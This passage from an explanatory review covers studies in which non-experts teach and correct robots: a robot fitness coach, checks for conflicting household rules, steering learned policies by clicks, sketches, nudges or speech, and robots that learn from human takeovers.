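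Winkle's dissertation, *Expert-Informed Design and Automation of Persuasive, Socially Assistive Robots* (2020), gives the fullest account. The fitness instructor was 24, had worked in the industry for five years and had a personal training qualification. Before the programme began, he spent 12.5 hours helping the researchers design the robot's actions, its remarks and the tablet. The programme determined when people ran and walked. The instructor taught the robot when to praise, joke, sympathise or push harder, and whether to sound positive, challenging or sympathetic.

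Ten people aged 26 to 60 signed up, and one dropped out after 14 sessions. They ran on a treadmill in a university gym that was closed to everyone else. Of the 232 sessions, the instructor supervised 151, and the robot led 32 (28 in the conference paper) on its own, using what it had learned. In the remaining 49, the robot followed fixed rules that the instructor had helped write.

During the supervised sessions, the software collected almost 13,000 examples:

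| What the instructor did | Examples |
|---|---|
| Chose an action without a suggestion | 6,782 |
| Approved a suggestion | 1,082 |
| Let a suggestion go ahead without responding | 614 |
| Cancelled a suggestion | 4,519 |

He cancelled 73% of the suggestions, and the rate did not fall as training went on. He was much happier with the robot's tone when it announced the next run or walk. After about the twentieth session of the study, he accepted every suggestion of this kind.

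### Learning when to say nothing

Most of the trouble came from the robot talking too much. For each action, the software finds the most similar past example and calculates

similarity = 1 − [(x₁ − x₁′)² + … + (xₙ − xₙ′)²] / n

expected reward = similarity × r

Here x₁ to xₙ describe the past situation and x₁′ to xₙ′ the present one, using features such as heart rate, speed and time since the last action, all scaled between 0 and 1. The reward r is +1 if the instructor chose or approved the action, 0 if he let it go ahead and −1 if he cancelled it. The software suggests the action with the highest expected reward if that reward exceeds a threshold.

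Even if the present differs considerably, by 0.3 on every feature, from a moment when the instructor praised a runner, the similarity is still 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, and so is the expected reward for praise. With thousands of examples, almost any moment will resemble one in which some remark was welcome. The threshold was meant to hold back weak suggestions, but the software produced a suggestion every time it checked, twice a second. The researchers had already limited the robot to one suggestion every 10 seconds, and they raised the interval to 30 seconds for the autonomous sessions.

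The instructor thought it was sometimes best to say nothing and let people "zone out" on long runs. He would then cancel a suggested remark, such as praise, without replacing it. The software recorded that praise was wrong at that moment, but not that any other remark would have been wrong too. Winkle suggests the robot may have failed to learn when to stay silent partly because "do nothing" was not among the actions it could choose. As in Sophie's Kitchen, the instructor had useful knowledge but no way to express it to the robot.

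Apart from timing, the autonomous coach behaved much like the supervised one. Winkle compared two sessions of each kind for each of the nine remaining runners. Praise was the most common action in both kinds, and jokes were rare. The autonomous robot expressed sympathy more often and never told anyone to speed up or slow down, which the instructor had seldom done either. Its choice of actions also differed significantly (p < 0.01) between two runners who the instructor thought needed different coaching, whereas the rule-based robot treated them almost identically.

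### What the runners noticed

The runners did not know when the robot began to work autonomously, and six of the nine gave no sign of noticing a change. After each session, they rated it as an instructor by choosing "great", "ok" or "not great". They chose "not great" after one of the 32 autonomous sessions and three of the 151 supervised ones.

The other three complained, mostly about timing. One said the robot repeated itself and spoke at the wrong points. Another found it hard to concentrate when the robot made long remarks in the last minutes of a run. The third said it told him to run while he was walking and asked how he was doing twice in a row.

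The instructor had praised the timing in his notes on all three of these sessions. He called one "great" and another "impressive", although he wondered whether one remark in the third had come too early. He caught other mistakes, such as the robot saying "not long now" with 30 minutes to go. But he was watching from a few metres away, and only the runner could tell how distracting a long sentence was at the end of a hard run. A domain expert's approval is therefore not enough to show that a robot suits the person it serves.

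At the end of the programme, five of the nine runners described the robot as motivating, three doubted that it had made much difference, and one found it annoying. Eight said they would exercise with one of the study's robots again. Five also stressed the importance of the instructor, who was present throughout and encouraged people after their runs, so the answers don't show how the runners would have felt about training with the robot alone. The study did not test whether the robot improved their running, because the sessions became harder as the runners became fitter.

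### Household rules that clash

The instructor taught mainly by example, but a household may prefer to give a robot explicit rules. In *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference*, Koay, Webster and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when a new rule conflicts with an old one. They used an ordinary three-bedroom house near the University of Hertfordshire, fitted with more than 60 sensors, and a mobile robot with an arm and a tray. The user first chooses an action on a screen, such as going to the kitchen, and then chooses when the robot should do it, such as when someone switches on the kettle.

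Each rule has a set of conditions, P, and a priority, π. If the conditions of several rules are met at once, the robot follows the one with the highest priority. The researchers define two main kinds of conflict between rules b₁ and b₂:

- b₁ overrides b₂ if P(b₁) ⊆ P(b₂) and π(b₁) > π(b₂).
- b₁ interferes with b₂ if P(b₁) ⊆ P(b₂) and π(b₁) = π(b₂).

The symbol ⊆ means that every condition of b₁ is also a condition of b₂. Suppose one rule sends the robot to the kitchen whenever the fridge is open. A second rule, with a lower priority, sends it to the sofa to report the open fridge when the fridge is open and someone is sitting there. The first rule applies whenever the second does, so the robot never follows the second. If the priorities are equal, it may follow either.

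A checking tool compares each new rule with the existing ones in less than a second. If it finds a conflict, it shows the user the two rules and the conditions they share. The user can then change or delete a rule, or ignore the warning.

Twenty people aged 26 to 69 tried the system. They were postgraduates, typically in computer science, or people who had asked to meet the robots, including some university staff. Eight had programmed robots before. The participants played newly hired technicians setting up the robot for Ethel, an imaginary older woman. One instruction was to have the robot go to the kitchen with its tray raised when the kettle was on. Another was to have it respond to the kettle by asking Ethel whether she was making tea and then going to the sofa.

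Everyone did some of the tasks with the checking tool and some without it. They then rated the system on a five-point scale:

| Statement | Agreed with the tool | Agreed without it |
|---|---|---|
| It helped me resolve inconsistencies in the instructions | 15 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| It helped me understand how behaviours can interfere | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Participants rated both statements significantly higher with the tool and found the system about as easy to use as without it. These results reflect participants' own impressions. Koay and colleagues did not test whether participants could explain a conflict or predict what the robot would do.

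Experience of programming robots made no significant difference to how much the tool helped. But with eight people who had this experience and twelve who didn't, the study was likely to detect only a very large difference. The twelve may also have included computer scientists, so they weren't necessarily lay users.

The definitions also miss some conflicts. One of Ethel's rules sends the robot to the kitchen when the kettle is on, and another sends it to the sofa when she is sitting there. If she sits down while the kettle is on, the robot has to choose between them. The tool gives no warning because neither rule's conditions include the other's. A user would have to notice the conflict by thinking ahead or watching the robot.

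Even when the tool finds a conflict, it can't determine what Ethel would want. Someone who knows her might know whether she needs the tray in the kitchen or company on the sofa.

### What knowledge of the task can replace

The fitness instructor is the only clear domain expert in these three studies, and his case shows how knowledge of a task can be useful even when a person can't put it into words. When he helped write the rules for the other version of the coach, he left out jokes and instructions to speed up because he could find no conditions under which they would always be appropriate, and a badly timed one could annoy or even endanger a runner. Yet he used both when he supervised the robot and could see the runner. *LEADOR* (2021), which proposes a design method based on this kind of live teaching, argues that the method captures the implicit knowledge experts use when they respond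 to a situation.

The fitness instructor still needed technical help from the researchers. He could tell that a remark was badly timed and choose a better one, but they worked out why the software kept talking and changed its settings after discussing the problem with him. They also removed two measurements of facial expression when vibration from the treadmill blurred the camera image. Senft and colleagues say that their method needs technical expertise only while people are designing the interaction, but the gym study also needed it during the programme.

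Only the instructor taught the robot coach, so the study can't show whether he succeeded because of his expertise. A roboticist or an attentive amateur might have done as well with the same tablet, which the instructor had the advantage of having helped to design. The psychology student's success suggests that specialist knowledge isn't always necessary, since most adults know enough about what animals eat to help with a game for nine-year-olds. A single supervisor can't establish this, though, and Senft and colleagues call for tests with others.

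We therefore know less about people who have neither kind of knowledge. They might recognise that a robot is being rude or repetitive, but not that a runner should slow down. *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which children tell a robot whether its answers are right or wrong while they are still learning the subject. A child who misunderstands the lesson can teach the robot the same mistake. The aim is partly for the child to learn by teaching, so the robot's accuracy isn't the only measure of success.

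Recent work in schools and homes does not yet confirm that domain knowledge makes up for a lack of robotics training. *A Humanoid Social Robot as a Teaching Assistant in the Classroom* (2025) concludes that students find such robots helpful and interesting despite communication problems, but that the robots aren't yet robust enough to always work autonomously. A teacher who knows the subject and the class may therefore still have to deal with technical faults.

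*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for a more direct test. The researchers will recruit people with no background in robotics or computer science who care for older adults, including nurses, therapists, relatives and neighbours. In a realistic home, the carers will guide a pair of robot arms by hand through household tasks, with automated advice instead of advice from a roboticist. On the last visit, the carers will choose the tasks themselves.

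The researchers will measure how much of each task the robot completes and how closely this matches the carer's estimate. They have not reported results yet. They plan to compare carers who receive training beforehand with carers who don't, which will show how much preparation helps. To find out what experience of care contributes, they would also need a group without that experience.

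## Correcting a robot by words, pointing and touch

The fitness instructor who trained Pepper could cancel a remark, but he couldn't tell the robot what was wrong with it. Newer systems let a person correct the robot by clicking on the right bowl, drawing a path on the camera picture, pushing the arm or saying "stay away from the laptop". The person doesn't have to write a repair rule, and the robot still makes most of the movement itself, unlike in a full takeover.

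These corrections are all incomplete, however. A click shows which bowl the person means but not how to grasp it, and a push may change several things when the person wanted to change only one. Software has to fill in the rest, and it may alter behaviour the person was happy with.

*Natural Language Feedback Lets You Correct Robots' Planning Failures*, an article on the technology site Hackster, describes an early attempt by Sharma and colleagues, in 2022, to correct a robot with words. Their robot used a planner, a program that searches for the path with the lowest total penalty. The system turned a sentence such as "stay away from the mustard" into an extra penalty for paths near the mustard, and the planner searched again. On tasks where the original planner had failed, the robot succeeded 81% of the time after one sentence and 93% after two. Many of today's robots instead use policies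 learned from demonstrations, which have no penalties for a sentence to change.

### Choosing among motions the robot has learned

*Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to correct such a policy without retraining it. The researchers, from MIT and the chipmaker NVIDIA, taught a robot arm in a toy kitchen by guiding it through 120 demonstrations, half of putting a bowl in the microwave and half of putting one in the sink. When several next actions made sense, the arm chose among them at random unless a person influenced the choice by clicking on an object in the camera picture, sketching a path or nudging the arm.

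For a click, the software measures how well a possible motion fits by its average distance from the chosen spot:

ξ = (1/T) Σ ‖sₜ − z‖

Here z is the spot, sₜ is the position of the robot's hand at step t, and T is the number of steps. For a sketch, the software compares each step of the motion with the matching point on the drawn line. A nudge replaces the first part of the motion with what the person did.

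The robot has a diffusion policy, a type of AI model that starts with a random path and cleans it up in small steps until it resembles the demonstrations. The researchers' method, stochastic sampling, adds the person's wishes to this process:

1. The software starts with a random path.
2. The policy calculates a change that would make the path more like the demonstrated motions.
3. The software calculates a change that would bring the path closer to the click or sketch.
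4. It applies a weighted sum of the two changes.
5. It puts some randomness back and repeats steps 2 to 4 a few times, then moves on to a less random version of the path.

The repetition in step 5 matters most. Without it, the method roughly adds a motion's plausibility to its fit with the person's input, whereas with repetition it roughly multiplies them. Suppose someone clicks on the left bowl and the robot has three options, each with made-up scores between 0 and 1:

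| Motion | Plausibility | Fit | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach for the right bowl | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| Reach for the left bowl by a practised route | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| Go straight to the left bowl through the microwave door | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the scores ranks the collision above the practised route, because the collision's perfect fit makes up for its zero plausibility. Multiplying them gives the collision a score of zero, so the practised route ranks higher.

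A simulated maze showed the same effect. The policy had learned only from paths without collisions, but the sketches could run through walls. Without steering, the paths lay 0.28 units from the sketch on average, and 1% of them hit a wall. Steering without repetition cut the distance to 0.18 but raised collisions to 6%. With repetition, the distance fell to 0.12 and collisions stayed at 1%.

The real kitchen was harder. A user watched the arm begin a randomly chosen action and tried to switch it to another:

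| Correction | Robot did the intended action | Robot acted successfully | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Click, without repetition | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Click, with repetition | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Nudge | 89% | 37% | 30% |

The middle column counts any successful action, even if it was the wrong one. An action also had to make sense at that point, so putting the bowl in the microwave before opening the door counted as a failure.

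The robot followed people's corrections most closely when they nudged it, but it also performed the task worst. In MIT News' *Robotic helper making mistakes?*, lead researcher Felix Yanwei Wang calls a nudge the most direct way to express what one wants, because a flat camera picture loses some information about the room. But a nudge can leave the arm somewhere the demonstrations never covered, and the robot then often failed to grasp the bowl. Touch may still be a useful signal, because this system used nudges only to overwrite the robot's motion, whereas Losey and colleagues treated a push as evidence about the person's aims and planned a new path from it.

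The system succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 34% for a robot without human help. The difference is 21 percentage points, not 21% as MIT News reports. That is a large gain, but in the other 45% of cases the robot did the wrong thing, did it badly or both.

The timing of the guidance matters too. In a simulated block-stacking task, people sketched in virtual reality to show which block the robot should take. When the sketch influenced every cleaning step, the robot went for the right block 86% of the time but completed only 15% of its moves. When it influenced only the first half of the steps, the robot went for the right block 83% of the time and completed 84% of its moves. The early steps settle roughly where the arm goes, so the person can choose the destination and leave the details of the movement to the policy. Wang and colleagues' project page also shows sketches that mark places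 to avoid.

MIT (2025) says in a short announcement that a layperson could guide a robot this way with no expertise in machine learning. The 2024 version of the paper contains no user study and lists one as future work. It reports measurements of what the real robot did, which are better evidence about the method than a questionnaire would be, but it doesn't identify the people who steered the robot. Most people could surely click on a bowl, but we don't yet know whether they would click in time or know what to do when the robot fumbled.

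Steering also does not change the policy, so the robot may reach for the wrong bowl again. MIT News suggests that the robot could store the corrections and learn from them later.

### From a drawn line to a lasting improvement

Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPrompt*, tested newcomers on a similar system and retrained robots on corrected runs. They also wanted to correct a robot whose policy would never produce the right motion by itself. The user draws a line or a point on the camera picture, or gives a rough direction. A small AI model, trained on 500 recordings of the same type of arm, turns this into a complete draft movement, a. The policy then revises a blurred version of the draft. In the basic form of the method, this is

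z = (1 − γ)a + γε

where ε is random noise. If γ is 0, the robot follows the draft exactly. If γ is 1, nothing of the draft remains and the policy acts alone. The software raises γ with each new stretch of movement, so the person's input dominates at first and the policy gradually takes over.

The researchers tried this with three policies on a real robot arm that put bread into a pot or one of two toasters. With π0.5, a large general-purpose policy, average progress on the task was about 60% without steering and between 72% and 90% with it, depending on the target. With each policy, the arm followed the person's input in at least 97% of interventions. That figure covers only movement in the directions the person specified, so if someone drew a line to the left and the arm moved left but also dipped too low, the correction could still count as a success.

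Six volunteers new to the system then each had a five-minute introduction and five attempts at steering the robot to put bread into a toaster. They made about as much progress as experienced users and far more than the robot did alone. Experienced users stepped in less often because they could anticipate failures, while newcomers more often had to rescue the robot after it failed. The volunteers had a set goal, and the researchers measured the robot's performance. But the volunteers were new only to this system and may have known a good deal about robots.

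To make the improvement last, Zou and colleagues retrained the policies on an equal mix of original demonstrations and steered runs. After two or three rounds, average success on the bread task rose by 21.3% across the three policies, and corrections per attempt fell from 2.60 to 0.47.

Successful runs were not always good training examples, because people's corrections could leave hesitations, detours and repeated gripper movements in the recording. The researchers therefore kept only successful runs that resembled expert demonstrations and didn't take too long. They compared 20 runs chosen this way with 20 successful runs chosen at random, and training on the selected runs led to better progress on all three tasks. The random ones made the arm's movements more jittery. The newcomers' test covered only steering, so it doesn't show how useful their runs would have been for training.

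### Using words to explain a push

Losey and colleagues handled ambiguous pushes by updating only what had changed most, which amounts to guessing what the person meant. QuickLAP, a system built at MIT by Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), uses what the person says while pushing.

If the driver of a partly self-driving car steers away from some traffic cones, the car also moves out of the centre of its lane. From the steering alone, software can't tell whether the driver wants to avoid the cones or leave the lane. The driver can clarify this by saying "Stay away from the cones", but those words don't specify how far away to stay.

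QuickLAP sends the sentence to a language model, together with a record of how the steering changed each feature. The model first marks which features the sentence is about. It then proposes a change, μ, to the weight of each feature and gives a confidence, m, between 0 and 1. The software combines this with the physical correction:

θᵢ ← θᵢ + (σᵢ²ΔΦᵢ + μᵢ) / (Λᵢσᵢ² + 1)

Here θᵢ is the weight of feature i in the robot's reward, and ΔΦᵢ is how much the steering changed that feature. The uncertainty of the words, σᵢ², is about ((1 − m)/m)² if we set the scaling constant to 1. Λᵢ controls how strongly the update preserves the old weight, and is about 1 for a feature the sentence refers to and about a million for any other.

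Suppose the steering raises the score for distance from cones by 0.4 and lowers the score for staying in lane by 0.3. For "stay away from the cones", let the model mark only the cones as relevant and propose a change of 1.5 with a confidence of 0.8. Then σ² is 0.0625, and the weight for cones rises by

(0.0625 × 0.4 + 1.5) / (1 × 0.0625 + 1) ≈ 1.44

For the vague "be careful", let the model mark both features as relevant and propose 0.5 for the cones and nothing for the lane, with a confidence of only 0.2. The results differ sharply:

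| What the driver says | Change in the weight for cones | Change in the weight for staying in lane |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.40 | −0.30 |
| "Be careful" | +0.41 | −0.28 |
| "Stay away from the cones" | +1.44 | 0.00 |

When the person steers without saying anything, the car learns to give less weight to staying in its lane, an unwanted side effect of a sensible correction. The clear sentence removes this side effect, but the vague warning barely helps in this example because the software relies on the steering instead.

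Even vague words helped more in simulations with an artificial driver than they do here. The car's error in learning the driver's priorities, where 0 is perfect, was 0.51 after steering alone, 0.28 with "be careful" and 0.17 with "steer clear of the cone".

After a pilot study in which 12 expert users corrected a simulated robot arm, Abi Nader and colleagues recruited 15 people they describe as non-experts. The participants practised driving a simulated car with a real steering wheel and pedals. They then watched the behaviour they were to teach, corrected the car by steering and speaking, and saw what it had learned. Everyone tried three versions of the software in random order. One learned from the steering alone, one updated the weights only from the language model's proposals, and the third was the full QuickLAP.

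The full version learned behaviour significantly closer to the target than the steering-only (p = 0.040) and language-only (p = 0.015) versions did. Participants preferred it to both, and found it more understandable and collaborative than the steering-only version. They did not find it significantly easier to use or more predictable.

The measurement of the car's behaviour is the strongest part of this study. The ratings are harder to interpret because people gave feedback in the same way for all three versions. The steering-only version ignored everything they said, so it is unsurprising that they did not find it collaborative. The researchers suggest that using the same procedure also explains why no version seemed easier to use than the others.

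Participants' instructions were messier than the simulated driver's. In the simulations, the language-only version had done almost as well as the full one, but participants said things like "move to the right lane", which did not correspond to any single feature. One told the car to stay away from an obstacle while mistakenly steering towards it. Another pronounced "cone" like "coin", which the language model could interpret correctly because there was a cone nearby and no coin. Such mistakes are a reason to combine speech and steering, since one can make up for a fault in the other.

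Recording and interpreting one spoken correction took roughly three to six seconds, although the researchers expect faster models to cut this to under a second.

### Editing the list of features

QuickLAP can change the weight of a feature only if someone has already put that feature on the robot's list. FLEX, described in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), lets a person change the list with an ordinary sentence. If the owner of a laptop types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model goes through three operations:

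1. It checks whether the existing features cover the complaint. If they don't, it adds one, such as distance from the laptop, and writes the code to measure it.
2. It works out the purpose behind the sentence and broadens features to match, for example from laptops to all electronic devices.
3. It checks each feature again and removes any that don't matter, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

The robot then learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each remaining feature. It doesn't use the sentence to set these weights, so "stay even further away from the laptop" has no effect if distance from the laptop is already on the list.

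The researchers illustrate why all three operations are necessary with a series of scenes in which the user wants the coffee kept away from electronics:

| Scene | What the user types | What FLEX should do |
|---|---|---|
| A bowl | "Go near the bowl", believing that the bowl matters | Add closeness to the bowl |
| A bowl and a laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop" | Add distance from the laptop |
| The bowl overlaps with the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | Remove the bowl |
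| A phone overlaps with the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop" | Nothing |
| The phone alone | "Don't spill on my phone too" | Broaden "laptop" to "electronics" |

In the fourth scene, the robot avoids the phone only because the laptop is in the same place. Phones aren't on the robot's list of things to avoid. The user sees it avoid both objects and correctly says it did well. The fault shows only when someone takes the laptop away. A roboticist watching the same run would be no more likely to spot the fault without reading the list or rearranging the table.

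In simple simulated tests that required all three operations, FLEX scored 0.99 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible behaviour) to 1 (the best). A method that could only add features scored 0.69, and one that started with a long list of features and removed the irrelevant ones scored 0.83.

Twelve people from a university, five of whom had little or no familiarity with robots, then tried FLEX and those two alternatives. They corrected a simulated arm that carried a cup of coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball. With each method, they typed five corrections in a row. Each participant had a preset preference to teach, such as keeping the candle away from flammable objects, and could replay the ideal movement next to the robot's current one. The arm was simulated because some of the alternatives made it move erratically, which would have been unsafe with a real one.

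Participants' ratings suggest that they mostly got the change they wanted. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method for doing the task as they wished (p = 0.035), and significantly higher than both alternatives for understanding their intentions. They also rated whether a correction had spoiled parts of the task that were already right. FLEX did significantly better here than the add-only method (p = 0.047), but its advantage over the removal method was not significant (p = 0.074). Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly.

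These are opinions about side effects, and the fourth scene shows that even a careful viewer can miss a side effect or a gap. The researchers therefore also gave the three systems the participants' sentences, along with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a real arm. By the end of each series, FLEX had learned the intended preference, while the alternatives got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. This test gives better evidence than the ratings do that ordinary sentences are good enough for the system. But the participants never corrected a physical robot, and the results don't separate the five novices from the other seven people. At home, someone would also have to provide the demonstrations.

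The language model also makes mistakes. When the researchers tested each operation separately on 105 trials, the model got 8.6% of additions, 5.7% of generalisations and 3.8% of removals wrong. If these errors were independent, about one sentence in six would lead to at least one wrong edit. Many such edits may do no harm at first. For instance, a robot that has wrongly dropped "distance from the candle" will behave normally until there is a candle on the table.

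FLEX also depends on the language model's common sense. The study's tasks suited it because nearly everyone wants to keep coffee away from electronics and flames away from tissues. According to *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, the method fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If someone wants the cup beside an old laptop but well away from a new phone, a single complaint about the phone could make the robot keep the cup away from the laptop too. The participants in the QuickLAP and FLEX studies all taught preferences that the researchers had chosen, so neither study tested how well people can teach a robot their own.

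## Noticing an error in time and taking over

A person who takes over from a robot gives it two kinds of feedback. The decision to step in is a judgement that the robot was going wrong, and the steering that follows is a short demonstration of what to do instead. The two can differ greatly in quality. A laptop's owner may see at once that a robot arm is carrying a cup towards the keyboard, yet steer the arm away clumsily.

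### How a robot learns from a takeover

Robots that only copy demonstrations tend to drift. Demonstrators rarely get into trouble, so the robot has few examples of recovering from it, and one small mistake can lead to an unfamiliar situation and more mistakes. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) explain in *RLIF* that the total error can grow with the square of the task's length. If the robot also learns from corrections in situations it reached by itself, the error grows only in proportion to the length. Doubling the task's length could then double the error instead of quadrupling it.

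A common way to collect such corrections is HG-DAgger, where HG stands for "human-gated":

1. The robot follows its policy while a person watches.
2. The person takes over whenever they see fit, and the software records what the robot sensed and what the person did.
3. The person hands control back, and may take over again later in the same run.
4. After a batch of runs, the software adds the recorded corrections to the training data and retrains the policy to copy them.
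5. The person supervises the new policy, and the cycle repeats.

At each moment, the robot carries out

action = g × (person's action) + (1 − g) × (robot's action)

where g is 1 while the person is in control and 0 otherwise. The person therefore supplies both g, the judgement, and the action, the demonstration. HG-DAgger copies the action and uses g only to decide when to record it, so a person who steers badly teaches the robot to move badly.

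### Learning from the decision to step in

RLIF, short for reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, does the reverse. Luo and colleagues base it on the observation that "it's easier to detect a mistake than it is to optimally correct it". In their example, a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation.

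RLIF gives a reward of −1 to the robot's last step before a takeover and 0 to every other step. Reinforcement learning then passes part of this penalty back to earlier steps, so the robot learns to avoid whatever leads to takeovers. If a reward counts 0.9 times as much for each step of delay, the last action before the takeover is worth −1, the one before it −0.9, and the one ten steps before the last about −0.35. The person's steering is still in the training data, but the robot isn't trained to copy it.

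This should suit people who judge better than they steer, and Luo and colleagues support the idea with a proof. Let J be how far the policy behind the person's judgement falls short of the best possible one, and let S be the same shortfall for the person's steering. Under their assumptions, the trained robot's shortfall is at most

min(J, S) + an allowance for mistakes too small to prompt a takeover

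For a robot that copies the steering, the first term of the limit is S alone. If J is 0.1 and S is 0.5, that term is 0.1 for RLIF and 0.5 for copying.

They tested this with simulated supervisors, each of which had one program for steering and a separate one for judging the robot. A score of 100 matches a reference expert:

| Task | Supervisor's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF | RLIF with takeovers at random moments |
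|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 90 | 73 | 88 | 43 |
| | 40 | 60 | 81 | 34 |
| | 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |
| Hopping on one leg | 110 | 80 | 109 | 94 |
| | 40 | 41 | 108 | 104 |
| | 15 | 25 | 108 | 75 |

With RLIF, the robot learned to hop well even from very poor steering. Results on the pen task were much worse when takeovers came at random, so their timing carried information in that task. The comparison with HG-DAgger isn't entirely even, because its supervisors stepped in when the robot's action differed from their own, while RLIF's relied on a separate and often better judgement of when to step in. When the researchers made that judgement worse, RLIF's results got worse too.

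An expert human operator also used RLIF to train a real arm, which learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in about 20 minutes and succeeded in every test. This result doesn't show that lay users' timing is good enough.

### When people step in

The simulated supervisors reacted to single bad actions. Real people seem to wait and see whether the robot is getting anywhere. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. All eight were familiar with remote control, so they weren't lay users in this respect. The researchers then tested three rules for predicting takeovers on recordings they had set aside:

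| Rule | Predictions that were right | Takeovers the rule caught |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at random, at people's average rate | 8% | 8% |
| The robot's latest action was poor | 11% | 45% |
| The robot had recently made little progress | 18% | 61% |

Progress was the best predictor, but more than four in five predictions based on it were wrong. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe the participants' task as stepping in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, which may have encouraged this pattern.

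If people take over only once the robot stalls, the action just before the takeover may not be the one that caused the problem. An arm might grip a peg at a bad angle and then push it against the hole for several seconds before anyone intervenes. RLIF penalizes the last push most heavily and needs more experience to trace the fault back to the grip.

The people's steering was also worse than methods such as HG-DAgger assume. The researchers divided the number of steps left to the goal after a person's action by the number left after the best available action. This ratio averaged 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations and 3.16 for takeovers, where 1 is ideal. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the person stepped in. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. These figures rely on a trained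 policy as the standard for the best action, but they suggest that even people used to remote control are often better at judging a robot's behaviour than at steering it.

Some of the steering replaced one good solution with another. A person might grasp an object from the left while the robot was learning to grasp it from the right, and a robot that copied the person would have to mix the two. Someone who takes over can show only one strategy at a time, whereas the Pac-Man volunteers could approve of several.

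Q-OIL, the learning method in the same paper, therefore treats a takeover as a hint about where to explore. It needs a reward for completing the task, and adds a small bonus, b, for actions taken during a takeover:

Q_hint(s, a) ← r + b + γ · Q_task(s′)

Here r is the task reward, s′ is the next situation and γ discounts later rewards. Q_hint guides the robot's choices, while Q_task is a separate estimate that leaves out the bonus. With a single estimate, the bonus would spread back to the actions that got the robot stuck, and the robot would learn that getting stuck leads to reward. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus has less influence on the robot's choices and the task reward has more. The robot also copies the person's actions a little.

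Four people then trained simulated robots on two tasks with six methods. Q-OIL did best, and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. RLIF might have succeeded with more time, but longer training also demands more patience from the people whose judgement it learns from. On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL learned to put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts. A method that combined the task reward with copying never completed the task, even though a person was in control for 25% of its training, compared with 18% for Q-OIL.

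### Reactions to a laundry robot

People unused to remote control may react to an error in other ways before they think of taking over. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task*, Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues (2025) asked 42 people to tell a "trainee robot" how to sort twelve pieces of clothing into four baskets. A human actor in mirrored sunglasses played the robot and, for 26 of the participants, deliberately got six items wrong, usually by dropping them in the wrong basket.

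Many participants treated a mistake as a chance to teach. They repeated the instruction more loudly, described the basket in more detail or explained what had gone wrong. Some apologised or wondered whether their own instructions had been unclear. One participant saw an error coming and said "No, not that one" before the item fell. Another stopped giving instructions when the actor failed to pick up a garment, and offered to do it themselves.

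Reactions also weakened with repetition. One participant laughed, smiled and leaned forward at the first error, but by the fourth only smiled and said "ok". Others showed no visible reaction from the start and calmly repeated the instruction. Barnard and colleagues hope that robots can use such signals to recognise when a person has noticed an error, but a robot that waited for surprise or laughter would miss many errors, especially later ones. Learning from takeovers has the same problem, because someone who stops intervening after growing used to a fault gives RLIF the same signal as someone who is satisfied.

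The researchers did not assess participants' expertise, and people may be more polite to an actor than to a machine. Sorting laundry also leaves people time to speak, but when a cup is about to spill onto a laptop, a detailed description of the right path would come too late.

### Sharing the controls

Poor steering does less damage if the robot helps with it. In Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, the person decides when to step in, but the robot goes on contributing to the movement:

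action = (1 − α) × (person's action) + α × (robot's action)

The robot's share, α, can be anything from 0 to 1. It depends on three quantities: S, how closely the two directions agree (1 for identical, −1 for opposite); C, how familiar the situation is from training, from 0 to 1; and M, how hard the person pushes the controller, also from 0 to 1. The software calculates

α = f(S) × f(C), where f(w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(w − M − 0.5)))

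Some made-up inputs show what this does:

| Person's input | S | C | M | Robot's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle, same direction as the robot | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 84% |
| The same, but in an unfamiliar situation | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Firm, same direction | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1% |
| Gentle, opposite direction | −1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0% |

The robot helps most when its movements roughly match the person's and the situation is familiar, and it gives way when the person insists. The software calculates α, which sets how control is shared, separately for horizontal movement, height and rotation, so someone can correct a gripper's height while the robot handles its angle. At each step, the software moves α only halfway to its new value to avoid a jolt. In a simulated coffee task, operators had nearly full control 0.2 seconds after they began to intervene, compared with 0.15 seconds in HG-DAgger.

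The robot then learns from the blended movement. In the coffee task, it succeeded in 5% of attempts after two rounds and 23% after three when the researchers trained it on the person's part alone, compared with 15% and 27% when they trained it on the blend.

Two of the researchers first supplied the corrections themselves. After five rounds, a real robot arm trained with shared control scooped almonds into a bag in 50% of attempts and put a can in a cupboard in 70%. When trained with full takeovers, the arm succeeded in 15% and 40% of attempts, respectively.

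They then recruited people with little experience and left out one volunteer who reported the highest possible level. On a scale from 0 to 5, the other 14 rated their experience of robotics at 1.3 on average and their experience of controlling a robot arm at 0.5. Each person worked on one of the two tasks. After six practice runs, they supervised four sets of five runs, covering both kinds of takeover and two versions of the robot's policy.

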